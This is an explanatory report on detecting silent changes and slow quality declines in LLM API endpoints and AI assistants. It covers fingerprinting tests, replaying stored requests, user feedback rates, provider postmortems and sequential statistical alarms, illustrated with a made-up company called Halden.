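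The researchers usually couldn't confirm a change, so they used a strict alarm rule. Their program compared the latest 24 hourly responses with the 24 before them. It reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule keeps false alarms rare but misses many small changes.

It can also miss a large change that happens slowly. Suppose the logprobs drift by 0.1 a day, some up and some down. Adjacent days then differ by far less than the threshold. After a month, the logprobs have moved by 3, enough to raise a token's probability from 2% to 40%, but the program has never reported anything.

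*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing every new round with a fixed baseline and accumulating the evidence. Its system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 requests per round and compares the meanings of the short replies. It detected changes to a model's family, version, serving software or numerical precision in the next hourly round, but took 18 rounds to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Although that change was small and sudden rather than a slow decline, the result shows how weak evidence can add up when the baseline stays fixed.

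### When the provider returns no probabilities

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned logprobs. According to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoning models don't support logprobs, although the user who quoted it got some from GPT-5.1.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs only the model's output tokens. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely start of the reply. At temperature 0, most prompts produce the same first token every time, even after a slight change in the model. When two tokens are nearly tied, tiny fluctuations on the server can change which one the model picks, and even a slight change in the model can make it pick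 the same one every time.

The temperature formula explains why this works. Suppose two tokens have tied scores and an update raises one score by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.5%. At 0.01 it rises to 88%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

To find border inputs, a program sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those whose first token varies. It then sends each of these prompts 50 times to establish a reference. After that, it sends five of them three times per round and compares the tokens with the reference. Even if the model hasn't changed, a prompt with two equally likely first tokens will produce three identical ones a quarter of the time, so this result from one prompt is weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would do so by chance in only about one round in 1,000.

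On an extended version of the same benchmark, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, while the next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at the same price. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs for 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms that the company made one of these changes on January 29, 2026, when it redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one.

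B3IT doesn't suit many of the models a company would now choose, because they don't accept a temperature of 0. Some also hide the start of their output. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 reasons before it answers unless the customer turns reasoning off, and by default it returns no text from that reasoning. In the B3IT study, two endpoints were impossible to monitor because hidden reasoning concealed the first token.

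For such models, Halden can still compare whole replies at the default temperature. It can also compare which tools the model chooses, as *AgentProv* (2026) proposes. For example, the model might respond to a certain request with an HR lookup 70% of the time in the spring and 50% in the fall, and with a document search the rest of the time. The MMD is then the squared distance between the two sets of shares, 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Tool choices are closer to the assistant's real work than its response to the letter "x" is.

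### What an alarm does not show

A change that triggers an alarm may not matter. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of endpoints on a programming test and found that the distance between two endpoints' replies was only moderately related to the gap in their accuracy (R² = 0.392). In the log probability study, one of the 37 suspected changes altered only the text of the tokens, not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial change in the software that converts text into tokens.

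Providers can also serve the same model in several legitimate ways, all of which may trigger a sensitive test. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore tests whether an endpoint falls outside the range of honest configurations. Its false alarms stayed within the permitted limit on all 26 honest endpoints tested, and it needed only a few hundred requests to detect a provider that substituted another model in 10% of cases.

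An alarm also does not reveal the cause. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between a provider that swaps one model for another and an endpoint whose behavior changes although the provider considers the model the same. Either of these, or a new type of chip, can trigger the same alarm. The sensible response is to run the full set of canary queries immediately, without waiting for the nightly run, and to read some of the answers.

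The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that a model hasn't changed, because some changes affect only a fraction of requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that one bug in August 2025 initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, 15 test requests would have had an 11% chance of including at least one affected request. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of requests, according to InfoQ (2025), which would have raised the chance to 93%. One or two odd replies still might not have triggered an alarm.

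A test of the model alone also misses changes in the product layer. All three faults that Anthropic found in Claude Code in April 2026 were in that layer, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that its programming interface was unaffected. A company sending "x" to that interface would have seen nothing unusual. If Halden's canary results get worse while the model test shows no change, the engineers should therefore examine their own prompt, index and tools first.

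### Replaying stored requests

To find out which layer caused a decline, engineers can replay stored requests while changing one layer at a time.

Suppose reviewers at Halden find that 76% of the assistant's answers to warranty questions are acceptable in November, down from 90% in September. In October, Halden moved to a newer pinned model, added the 100-word cap to the system prompt, rebuilt the document index, and connected the assistant to a new warranty database. The old model is available until January.

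The engineers take 200 warranty questions from September's traces and check that the correct answers haven't changed. They recreate the old index and database by giving the model the passages and lookup results saved in the traces, which also prevents a replay from repeating an action, such as filing a warranty claim. They then run the questions in seven configurations, and reviewers score the answers without knowing which configuration produced them.

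| Model | System prompt | Index | Database | Acceptable answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | Old | Old | 90% |
| New | New | New | New | 76% |
| New | Old | Old | Old | 89% |
| Old | New | Old | Old | 88% |
| Old | Old | New | Old | 90% |
| Old | Old | Old | New | 91% |
| New | New | Old | Old | 77% |

The first two runs reproduce the decline. If the all-old run had scored only 76%, the cause would have been something the traces don't record, such as the provider's serving software. The engineers also repeat the first run unchanged and get 88%, so differences of two points may be noise.

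The new model and the new prompt together account for nearly all of the decline, though none of the four changes explains it alone. An older line in the prompt requires the full text of any warranty clause, which often exceeds the new 100-word cap. The old model gave the full clause anyway, but in the failed answers the new model cuts it short to stay within the cap. The engineers exempt warranty clauses from the cap and rerun the questions to confirm the fix.

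They could have found this combination sooner by also working backward from the November configuration. Restoring either the old model or the old prompt would have brought the score back to nearly 90%. Badagi and colleagues rate changing the model and prompt at the same time as the riskiest kind of update, and recommend testing each change separately before testing them together.

Engineers can apply the same technique to single lines of a prompt. In April 2026, Anthropic removed lines from Claude Code's system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests than it had used before release. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, caused by a line that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task required more detail. The line had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic says it did harm in combination with other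 prompt changes.

If the provider had already retired the old model, Halden could have scored the stored September answers to get the first row. It could also have run the new model with the old prompt, index and database. A score near 90% would have pointed to Halden's own changes, while a score near 76% would have pointed to the model or its serving. But Halden couldn't have tested the old model with the new prompt, so it might have blamed the prompt alone.

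Replaying single requests can miss faults that depend on what happened earlier in a conversation. One of the Claude Code bugs appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and then deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn. A fresh request would never have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside Anthropic, and finding the cause took over a week. To reproduce a fault like this, engineers have to replay the whole conversation, including the pauses.

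Providers can test layers that their customers can't see. In fall 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had gotten worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI tested it on each type of hardware, on successive versions of the software, across two months of prompt changes, and with web search on and off. The team also compared the exact tokens that reached the model under different versions of the programming interface. It found two extra line breaks in the requests and concluded that they did no harm, although a sensitive test of the model might have detected them.

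The search found several small problems but no large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it. Quality also fell when Codex repeatedly summarized a long conversation to make room for more text, which was happening to users more often. A separate bug, which affected less than 0.25% of sessions, made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer. Halden could have detected the effect of long conversations by replaying them, but it cannot choose the hardware.

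### Asking the provider

Once Halden has ruled out its own layers, it can only ask the provider, which may not answer. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues contacted several providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they couldn't share details, and neither confirmed nor denied a specific change, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

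Parasail was more forthcoming. When Stability Monitor flagged a change at Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed to Leshin and colleagues that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. This supports Stability Monitor's finding that something had changed, but it doesn't show whether customers got worse results.

OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of the complaints about their coding agents only after many users had complained in public. Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models," which is a statement about intent. It had deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to make it faster, knowing from its own tests that results would be slightly worse, and later called this the wrong tradeoff. When Halden contacts its provider, it should therefore ask what changed between two dates, including default settings and hardware,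 rather than whether the provider has degraded the model.

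## User reports: what employees notice and what they pass on

OpenAI and Anthropic examined their coding agents because users complained. Employees can warn a company's own engineers in the same way, and they sometimes catch faults that logs and canary queries miss. But they don't report most bad answers.

### From a bad answer to a report

When the assistant gives a Halden technician the wrong deadline for his expenses, he may not notice until payroll rejects his claim. Even then, he may blame payroll or his own memory. If he does suspect the assistant, he still has to decide that reporting the error is worth his time. If he reports it, someone has to connect his report with similar ones, because a single wrong deadline looks like an ordinary mistake.

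Bad answers drop out at every step, and the losses multiply:

reports = bad answers × share noticed × share of noticed answers that employees report

If the assistant gives 500 bad answers in a month, and employees notice 30% of them and report 2% of those, the engineers get an average of three reports (500 × 0.30 × 0.02). If a change then doubles the number of bad answers, they can expect six. But even without a change, they would get six or more in about one month in twelve, so they couldn't be confident that anything had changed.

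A better report button solves only part of this, because employees can't report bad answers they don't notice. If they reported 10% of the ones they noticed, the engineers would get 15 reports. Reporting all of them would raise that to 150, but the engineers would still get no reports of the 350 that employees didn't notice.

### How often people rate an answer

The 30% and the 2% are made up, but real tools also get little feedback. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that answers NVIDIA employees' questions about subjects such as company policies, benefits and IT. In its first three months, employees clicked thumbs-down on 495 answers and thumbs-up on 729. The assistant received about 2,000 questions a week, so these were roughly 2% and 3% of all answers. Shukla and colleagues call participation low relative to the company's 30,000 employees,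 but only about 800 people used the assistant in a typical week.

Users of a public tool that comments on research papers upvoted 1.5% of the comments and downvoted 1.0%, according to *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026). In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant inside the company for nine weeks. The developers rated only about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers also had a language model judge the tone of each follow-up message. It classified 7% of all turns as negative and 1% as positive, and a manual check of a sample confirmed 85% of the negative labels.

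The Google data also allow a rough estimate of how often dissatisfied users rate a reply. About 2,500 messages had a negative tone, and at most 32 of the replies that prompted them, little more than 1%, also had a rating. But some of these messages were only corrections, and a developer who has just typed "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" may see no point in also pressing a button.

Rao and colleagues report that a participant in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Rating buttons seem to attract satisfied people too. About 60% of the ratings at NVIDIA were positive, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three quarters of users' ratings of Claude in October and November 2024 were positive. People who click are still self-selected, so the share of thumbs-down ratings isn't a reliable estimate of the share of bad answers.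 Changes in that share over time can be informative, provided the same kinds of people keep clicking.

### What hospitals and aviation have measured

Research on hospitals covers more of the steps between an error and a report, because auditors can search patient records for errors that nobody reported. Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues did this at two Australian children's hospitals and found 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors (*Paediatric medication incident reporting*). Staff had noticed 580 of them and reported 25. Westbrook, Li and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern at two teaching hospitals in Sydney (*What are incident reports telling us?*).

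| | Noticed | Reported, as a share of those noticed | Reported, as a share of all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halden (made up) | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 26% | 4% | 1.1% |
| Westbrook and colleagues | 22% | 6% | 1.3% |

The hospital figures in the middle column assume that staff had noticed every error they reported. Staff missed 33 of the 40 errors that harmed a child, but they reported four of the seven they noticed. An AI tool's most damaging mistakes may likewise go unreported mainly because nobody recognizes them.

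More reports don't necessarily mean more errors. Of the two Sydney hospitals, the one with more reports had a lower error rate. If Halden's warranty team files more reports than its service team, the warranty team may be checking the answers more carefully.

Staff also leave out events they consider normal. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals had recorded known cases of harm in any reporting or surveillance system. Of 266 cases, 49% were missing and another 16% were unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. In 46% of the missing cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm. Employees at Halden may similarly not report a bad answer because they consider it normal for AI tools.

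Reviewers find far more adverse events by searching patient records for warning signs, such as an abnormal laboratory value, than by relying on voluntary reports. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review in which voluntary reporting found about 4% as many adverse events as this method. At Halden, reviewers could use rephrased questions and help-desk tickets as warning signs when choosing which traces to read.

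People report a much larger share of incidents in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received reports of 47% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in 2009–2013, up from 42% in the previous five years, according to Avionics Today's *FAA Wildlife Strike Report Sees Increased Reporting* (2015). A bird strike can leave a dent or a carcass, and pilots, mechanics and control tower staff can all report it. Usually only one employee sees an AI tool's wrong answer, and that employee may not know it is wrong.

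The number of reports can also grow because people report smaller incidents. The share of reported wildlife strikes that damaged the aircraft fell from 18% in 1995 to 4% in 2024, according to the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025). Better wildlife control probably explains some of the drop, and more reporting of harmless strikes may explain much of the rest. If Halden makes reporting easier, it should expect more reports even if the assistant's behavior doesn't change.

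### Two cases in which users were right

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two periods in which users complained and turned out to have good reason.

In August 2025, three bugs overlapped in Anthropic's systems. One of them, starting on August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change on August 29 to how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

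On August 25, a configuration error made Claude occasionally produce tokens that didn't fit the context, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. At about the same time, new code exposed a flaw in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, so Claude sometimes failed to consider the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this flaw. Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause.

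The three faults of spring 2026 were Claude Code's lower default effort, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning after an idle hour, and word limits that lowered one evaluation score by 3%. Anthropic had lowered the effort because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. After the bug deleted its reasoning, Claude kept working, but increasingly without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices.

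| Fault | Start | First reports | Recognition | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrouted requests | Aug 5, 2025 | Early August | Investigation opened in late August | Sept 4; rollout to Anthropic's own platforms complete by Sept 16 |
| Corrupted output | Aug 25, 2025 | No separate date; complaints surged on Aug 29 | By Sept 2 | Sept 2 |
| Dropped tokens | Aug 25 or 26, 2025 | No separate date | By Sept 4 | Sept 4 (Haiku 3.5), Sept 12 (Opus 3) |
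| Lower default effort | Mar 4, 2026 | Soon after the change | By Apr 7 | Apr 7 |
| Lost reasoning | Mar 26, 2026 | No separate date | By Apr 10, after more than a week of searching | Apr 10 |
| Word limits | Apr 16, 2026 | No separate date | By Apr 20 | Apr 20 |

Anthropic's evaluations missed the 2025 bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also noisy, and Anthropic did not run them continuously on its live systems. When complaints surged on August 29, the company's staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which seemed routine.

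Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis. They limit when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a bug. User reports gave them evidence they could not easily get otherwise. Reports also showed that one repair was incomplete. Anthropic first fixed the dropped tokens in Haiku 3.5 and extended the fix to Opus 3 eight days later, after noticing complaints that matched the bug.

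Anthropic's employees used Claude Code heavily in 2026, but many had a different version from customers. Even when staff tested the public version, an unrelated change in how it displayed reasoning suppressed a bug in most sessions. Word limits also passed the evaluations before release because those evaluations were too narrow. Anthropic says it could make the repairs because users sent feedback through the program or posted reproducible examples online.

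The lower default effort is a different kind of failure, because Anthropic chose it deliberately and misjudged how much users would mind. It announced the change in a dialog box and later added notices at startup, but most users stayed at medium effort. Many users who were unhappy with the results could have restored the old behavior themselves.

Users were better at recognizing symptoms than causes. The blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) complains that Opus 4.1 had also been "awful" and suggests that Anthropic may have lowered quality on purpose to manage load. Opus 4.1 did have problems, and Willison (2025) noted in *Anthropic status* that Anthropic had acknowledged 56.5 hours of faults in Opus 4 and 4.1. But Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. If that is true, the blogger was wrong about the motive,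 although a load-balancing change did make the misrouting worse.

The mix of faults also made the complaints look inconsistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that symptoms in 2026 depended on when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on. Someone who compared the complaints might have found a different problem in each and concluded that users were imagining things.

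These two cases show that a provider with extensive evaluations can miss faults that its users see. They don't show how reliable complaints are in general, because a company is unlikely to publish a long postmortem when users complain and it finds nothing, and it can't write one about a fault that nobody noticed.

### From millions of users to 3,000 employees

Halden's employees ask the assistant about 1,000 questions a week. If a fault like the misrouting spoiled 0.8% of the answers, employees would get eight bad answers a week. At the made-up rates used earlier, Halden could expect about one report every 21 weeks, but the misrouting lasted only about a month. Even a fault that spoiled 16% of answers for a whole week would add only about one report.

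At a provider that handles ten million requests a week, a fault affecting the same 0.8% of requests would produce about 480 extra reports a week. But if an eighth of the provider's answers are bad without the fault, as at Halden, it gets about 7,500 reports a week anyway, and the fault raises that by only 6%. That may be why Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation.

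Halden therefore can't rely on counting reports, but it can investigate each one thoroughly. Its engineers can call the technician, look up the correct deadline and read the retrieved passage. For a fault that always produces the same error, such as an outdated policy in the index, one report may be enough to find it and fix it for everyone. A fault that occurs at random is much harder to find, because the engineers may ask the same question again and get a correct answer.

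### Complaints about an unchanged tool

As the novelty wears off and their expectations rise, employees may also complain that a tool has become worse when it hasn't. Someone who was impressed in January that the assistant could find the travel policy at all may be annoyed in June when it overlooks an exception.

People also give a tool harder work as they come to trust it. Suppose a technician starts with simple lookups, and the assistant gets 95% of them right. He then moves on to comparing warranty terms across several pump series, where it gets 70% right. He will see six times as many mistakes per question, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

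User satisfaction can differ from correctness. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer he doesn't understand but satisfied with a plausible one that contains a subtle error.

It isn't clear how often people complain of a decline that hasn't happened. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* examined the comments that users had voted down and found that most were unhelpful, and that 71% were false positives, nitpicks or unreasonable requests for detail. This suggests that people who click thumbs-down usually have a reason. However, users can be right that an answer was bad even if the tool never gave a better one.

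A blind comparison can help settle this. Halden draws 100 questions at random from the spring's traces, checks that the right answers haven't changed since then, and puts the questions to the current assistant. Employees who know the subject see the old and new answers side by side, in random order and without dates. They pick the better answer or declare a tie.

If the assistant hasn't changed, each version should win about half of the pairs that aren't ties. With n such pairs, of which the old answers win w, the engineers can calculate

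z = (w − n/2) / (√n/2)

If nothing has changed, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. Suppose 40 pairs are ties and the old answers win 42 of the other 60. Then z is (42 − 30)/3.87, or 3.1, and the complaints are probably justified. If the old answers win only 33, z is 0.8, which is no real evidence of a decline. The engineers still couldn't rule out a small decline, because 33 wins would be unsurprising even if the old answers were better in 60% of the pairs that aren't ties.

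The questions used to compare answers shouldn't come only from complaints. Employees complain about bad answers, so almost any other answer to the same question will look better, including a second attempt by the unchanged assistant. The people comparing the answers also need the relevant document in front of them, or they may choose the more confident answer over the correct one.

If the comparison shows no difference but the complaints continue, employees may be asking harder questions. Halden can check by running this month's questions through both the current assistant and the spring configuration, if the old model is still available. If both do equally badly, the assistant has not degraded, but it may still need improvement because employees now want it for work it never did well.

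### A reporting channel for Halden

Employees should be able to report a bad answer with one click on a button next to it, and the click should attach the trace to the report. Existing monitoring software can do this. Langfuse's *User Feedback*, for example, describes how the company's product stores ratings as scores linked to traces.

A case at NVIDIA shows why the trace matters. An employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has, and the assistant replied that it didn't have enough information. The software had sent the question to the part that handles public holidays instead of the part that handles company policies, which the employee had no way of knowing. According to Shukla and colleagues, users' comments sometimes fail to identify the real cause. Halden should therefore use its form to ask employees what answer they expected, and leave the diagnosis to the engineers.

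NVIDIA also restricted the storage of complete questions and answers for privacy reasons, which limited its analysis. Halden could show employees exactly what a report will contain and let them remove personal details before sending it. It should also keep the reports from their managers, since employees may hesitate to criticize a tool that managers are pressing everyone to use.

Help-desk tickets can reveal problems that employees didn't realize the assistant had caused. When a technician asks payroll why it rejected his late claim, the clerk can ask where he got the deadline and, if it came from the assistant, mark the ticket "AI answer involved". A short list of codes, such as wrong fact, outdated fact, refusal and missing detail, lets staff count similar cases later.

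One named person should read all the reports and coded tickets every week and place them on the same timeline as changes to the tool. A surge in reports after a routine update would then be harder to overlook than it was at Anthropic on August 29. Without someone responsible, reports may go unaddressed. HHS OIG found that hospitals investigated few of the harm events they had captured and made improvements in response to even fewer.

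At Halden's volume, one person can probably do this without automation. A team at NVIDIA found that reviewing 250 negative ratings by hand took too long to be practical at a larger scale. The team also used a judge model, which flagged 140 routing errors, but only 32 were real. By these counts, 77% of the judge's flags were wrong, though Shukla and colleagues report that figure as the rate at which it detected routing errors.

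People who report a fault should hear what the engineers found, even if the tool's answer was correct. Otherwise they may conclude that nobody reads the reports. There is some evidence that contact with potential reporters helps. Avionics Today attributes better reporting of wildlife strikes partly to the FAA's continuing outreach.

Halden also needs to hear from people who don't report anything. The literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed suggests that some users stay silent because reporting is too much work or because they don't know they can. Workshop participants asked how to reduce the burden on users, a question the NIST report leaves open. Small random samples are one way to limit that burden. If Halden polled 50 of its 3,000 employees a month, each would get a request about once every five years. A question about one recent answer ("Did this turn out to be right?") takes less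 effort than a general satisfaction survey and is probably more informative.

Halden could measure its own reporting chain much as the hospital auditors did. Suppose reviewers find 26 bad answers in a random sample of 200 and ask the employees who received them whether they had noticed anything wrong. If eight had, employees noticed about 31% of the bad answers, although with so few cases the true figure could easily be 15% or 50%. The other 18 employees would also learn not to rely on the answers they got.

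The poll should include people who have stopped using the assistant. At Google, developers whose messages had a more negative tone in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to return in the next four (a correlation of only 0.15). When dissatisfied people leave, complaints fall even if the answers are just as bad. If ten technicians file most of Halden's complaints and six give up on the assistant, the number of reports may drop by half. The logs show who used the assistant every week in the spring and hasn't opened it since. Some of these people will have changed jobs or found a tool they like better, but others may describe a fault that nobody had reported.

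## How long a slow decline takes to detect

Anthropic could eventually tie each of its faults to a date, but a slow decline has no such date. Suppose 90% of the Halden assistant's answers are acceptable in spring, and the share then falls by half a percentage point a week, to 84% after twelve weeks. At 1,000 questions a week, the number of bad answers rises from 100 a week to 160. A technician who asks five questions a week would get a bad answer about every two weeks at the start and every nine days at the end, and probably wouldn't notice the difference.

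The detection delay is the time between when a change starts and when Halden recognizes it as a real problem. For a slow decline, the delay depends mainly on how many answers Halden scores, what it compares them with, and how many false alarms it will accept.

### How many answers a comparison needs

To compare the rates of good answers in two periods, Halden needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2p(1 − p)/δ²

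scored answers from each period. Here p is the rate in the first period and δ is the fall that Halden wants to detect. The factors 1.96 and 0.84 again stand for 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detection. For a three-point fall from 90%, n is 7.84 × 0.18/0.0009, or about 1,570 answers on each side. (The formula slightly understates the need, because results vary more at 87% than at 90%. Allowing for that gives about 1,770.)

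Detecting the full six-point fall takes about 390 answers on each side of the comparison, but detecting a half-point fall takes about 56,000, more than a year of Halden's questions. Even 1,570 answers would take a reviewer 78 hours at three minutes each. For comparison, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people at Netflix rated about 300 AI-written explanations a week during an online test with tens of millions of members. This report assumes that Halden reviews 200 answers a week, which takes ten hours.

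### Comparing with last week or with last spring

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) distinguishes between comparing current data with recent data (a moving reference) and comparing them with data saved before any drift (a fixed reference). For detecting a slow decline, the choice of reference matters more than sample size.

If Halden compares each week's 200 answers with the previous week's, the difference has a standard error of 3 points, six times the weekly decline. The test has a 5.3% chance of a significant result each week, compared with 5% if nothing is changing. It can barely distinguish the decline from no change, and that would remain true even if the rate fell to 50% at the same pace.

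Suppose Halden has a fixed baseline of 800 answers from the four weeks before the decline. The gap from that baseline grows every week while the noise stays almost the same, so the chance of a significant result rises from about 21% in week 6 to 57% in week 12.

A moving reference is still useful for detecting sudden faults. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that small comparison windows are good at catching sudden drift but may miss gradual change, so Halden could compare against both a moving reference and the fixed baseline. Halden also needs a rule for replacing the fixed baseline. A new model may justify replacing it, but if the engineers reset it in week 6 for convenience, later comparisons will not show the three points already lost.

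### Adding up small shortfalls

Testing each week separately wastes evidence, because five slightly bad weeks in a row mean more than one. The cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds the shortfalls together:

S_t = max(0, S_t−1 + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the shortfall in week t, which is 90 minus that week's percentage of good answers. The allowance k accounts for ordinary variation and is commonly half the fall to be detected, so k is 1.5 for a three-point fall. The sum S never drops below zero, so a run of good weeks can't offset a later decline. An alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold, here 5.

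| Week | Good answers | x | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 91.0% | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88.0% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 88.0% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 85.5% | 4.5 | 5.5 |

In these made-up results, the alarm comes in week 6, although no single week differs significantly from the baseline.

The threshold sets the trade between speed and false alarms. These are approximate averages for 200 scored answers a week:

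| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Detection delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 months | 5 weeks |
| 5 | 2 to 3 years | 6 weeks |
| 8 | More than 10 years | 8 weeks |

Raising the threshold from the lowest setting to the middle one delays detection by about a week but removes most of the false alarms, so it is probably worth doing. Every method involves some trade-off between delay and false alarms. According to *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), there are theoretical lower bounds on the delay, and Page's chart approaches them as false alarms become rare. However, that result applies to a sudden switch between two known distributions, and Halden has neither a sudden switch nor known distributions.

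The chart also depends heavily on the baseline. If the true starting rate was 89% instead of 90%, an unchanged assistant would trigger a false alarm about every five months at a threshold of 5. An error of one percentage point is quite likely with a baseline of 800 answers.

### Looking every night

Suppose Halden tests its canary results for a significant change every night at the 5% level. If nothing ever changes, it will get about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). After investigating a dozen of these, engineers may ignore a real alarm.

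In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) monitored streams of scores by repeating an ordinary significance test at the 5% level whenever a new score arrived. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

The simplest fix is a stricter cutoff. Halden could limit the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5% by using a cutoff of 0.05/365 each night. With the 60 canaries from the earlier example, this would raise the minimum detectable drift from 5.4 to about 9 points, which is larger than the whole decline.

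Sequential tests let people check the results as often as they like. One family treats the test as a series of bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. Suppose Halden starts with $1 and bets on each scored answer being bad. A bad answer multiplies the money by 1.45 and a good one by 0.95. If 10% of answers are bad, the bet is fair, because 0.1 × 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1. By Ville's inequality, a series of fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. Halden can therefore check after every answer and raise the alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. If the betting starts when the decline does, the money typically reaches $20 in about week 9.

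This simple version has a serious flaw for long-running tools. After ten good weeks, the $1 would typically have shrunk to less than a ten-millionth of a dollar, and a later decline would take far too long to win it back. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a remedy that starts a new bet with a fresh $1 at every observation and adds up all the money. An alarm at $30,000 then guarantees an average of at least 30,000 answers between false alarms, or 150 weeks at Halden. (Page's chart does something similar when it returns to zero.)

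With the same bets, Halden's alarm would come in about week 7, only a week later than the chart's. The chart achieves its false alarm rate only if the engineers estimated normal variation correctly, and it isn't always the better detector. Li calibrated the closely related Page–Hinkley detector, which kept false alarms within the limit but detected one real change only 8% of the time.

### Monitoring with few or no scored answers

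Zhou and colleagues' method needs no scores. As texts arrive, it learns which features distinguish them from a saved reference set, and bets on those features. They tried it on clinical notes that an AI tool drafted at a University of California hospital system, using the 60 days before and after a known model update. It detected the update faster than monitors with features chosen in advance. Because the method doesn't measure whether a change is an improvement, people had to judge that themselves. The new drafts were more concise and needed less restructuring, and many doctors considered them better.

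Quality measures that don't compare replies with correct answers can rise while accuracy falls. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined long sessions in which models lost accuracy as the conversation history grew. Automatic quality measures rose in the same sessions because the models' replies became more alike and remained coherent. An alarm triggered by a drop in those measures would have missed the loss of accuracy.

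A compromise is to combine a few human scores with many from a judge model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small question-answering model, with one human-labeled answer and fifteen judge-labeled answers per step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error rate since the start passed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm about 220 steps after the limit was passed, only slightly sooner than human labels alone, which took about 250 steps. Stronger judges shortened the delay more. Monitors with no human labels need assumptions that are hard to check, and one such monitor never raised an alarm in the paper's image test.

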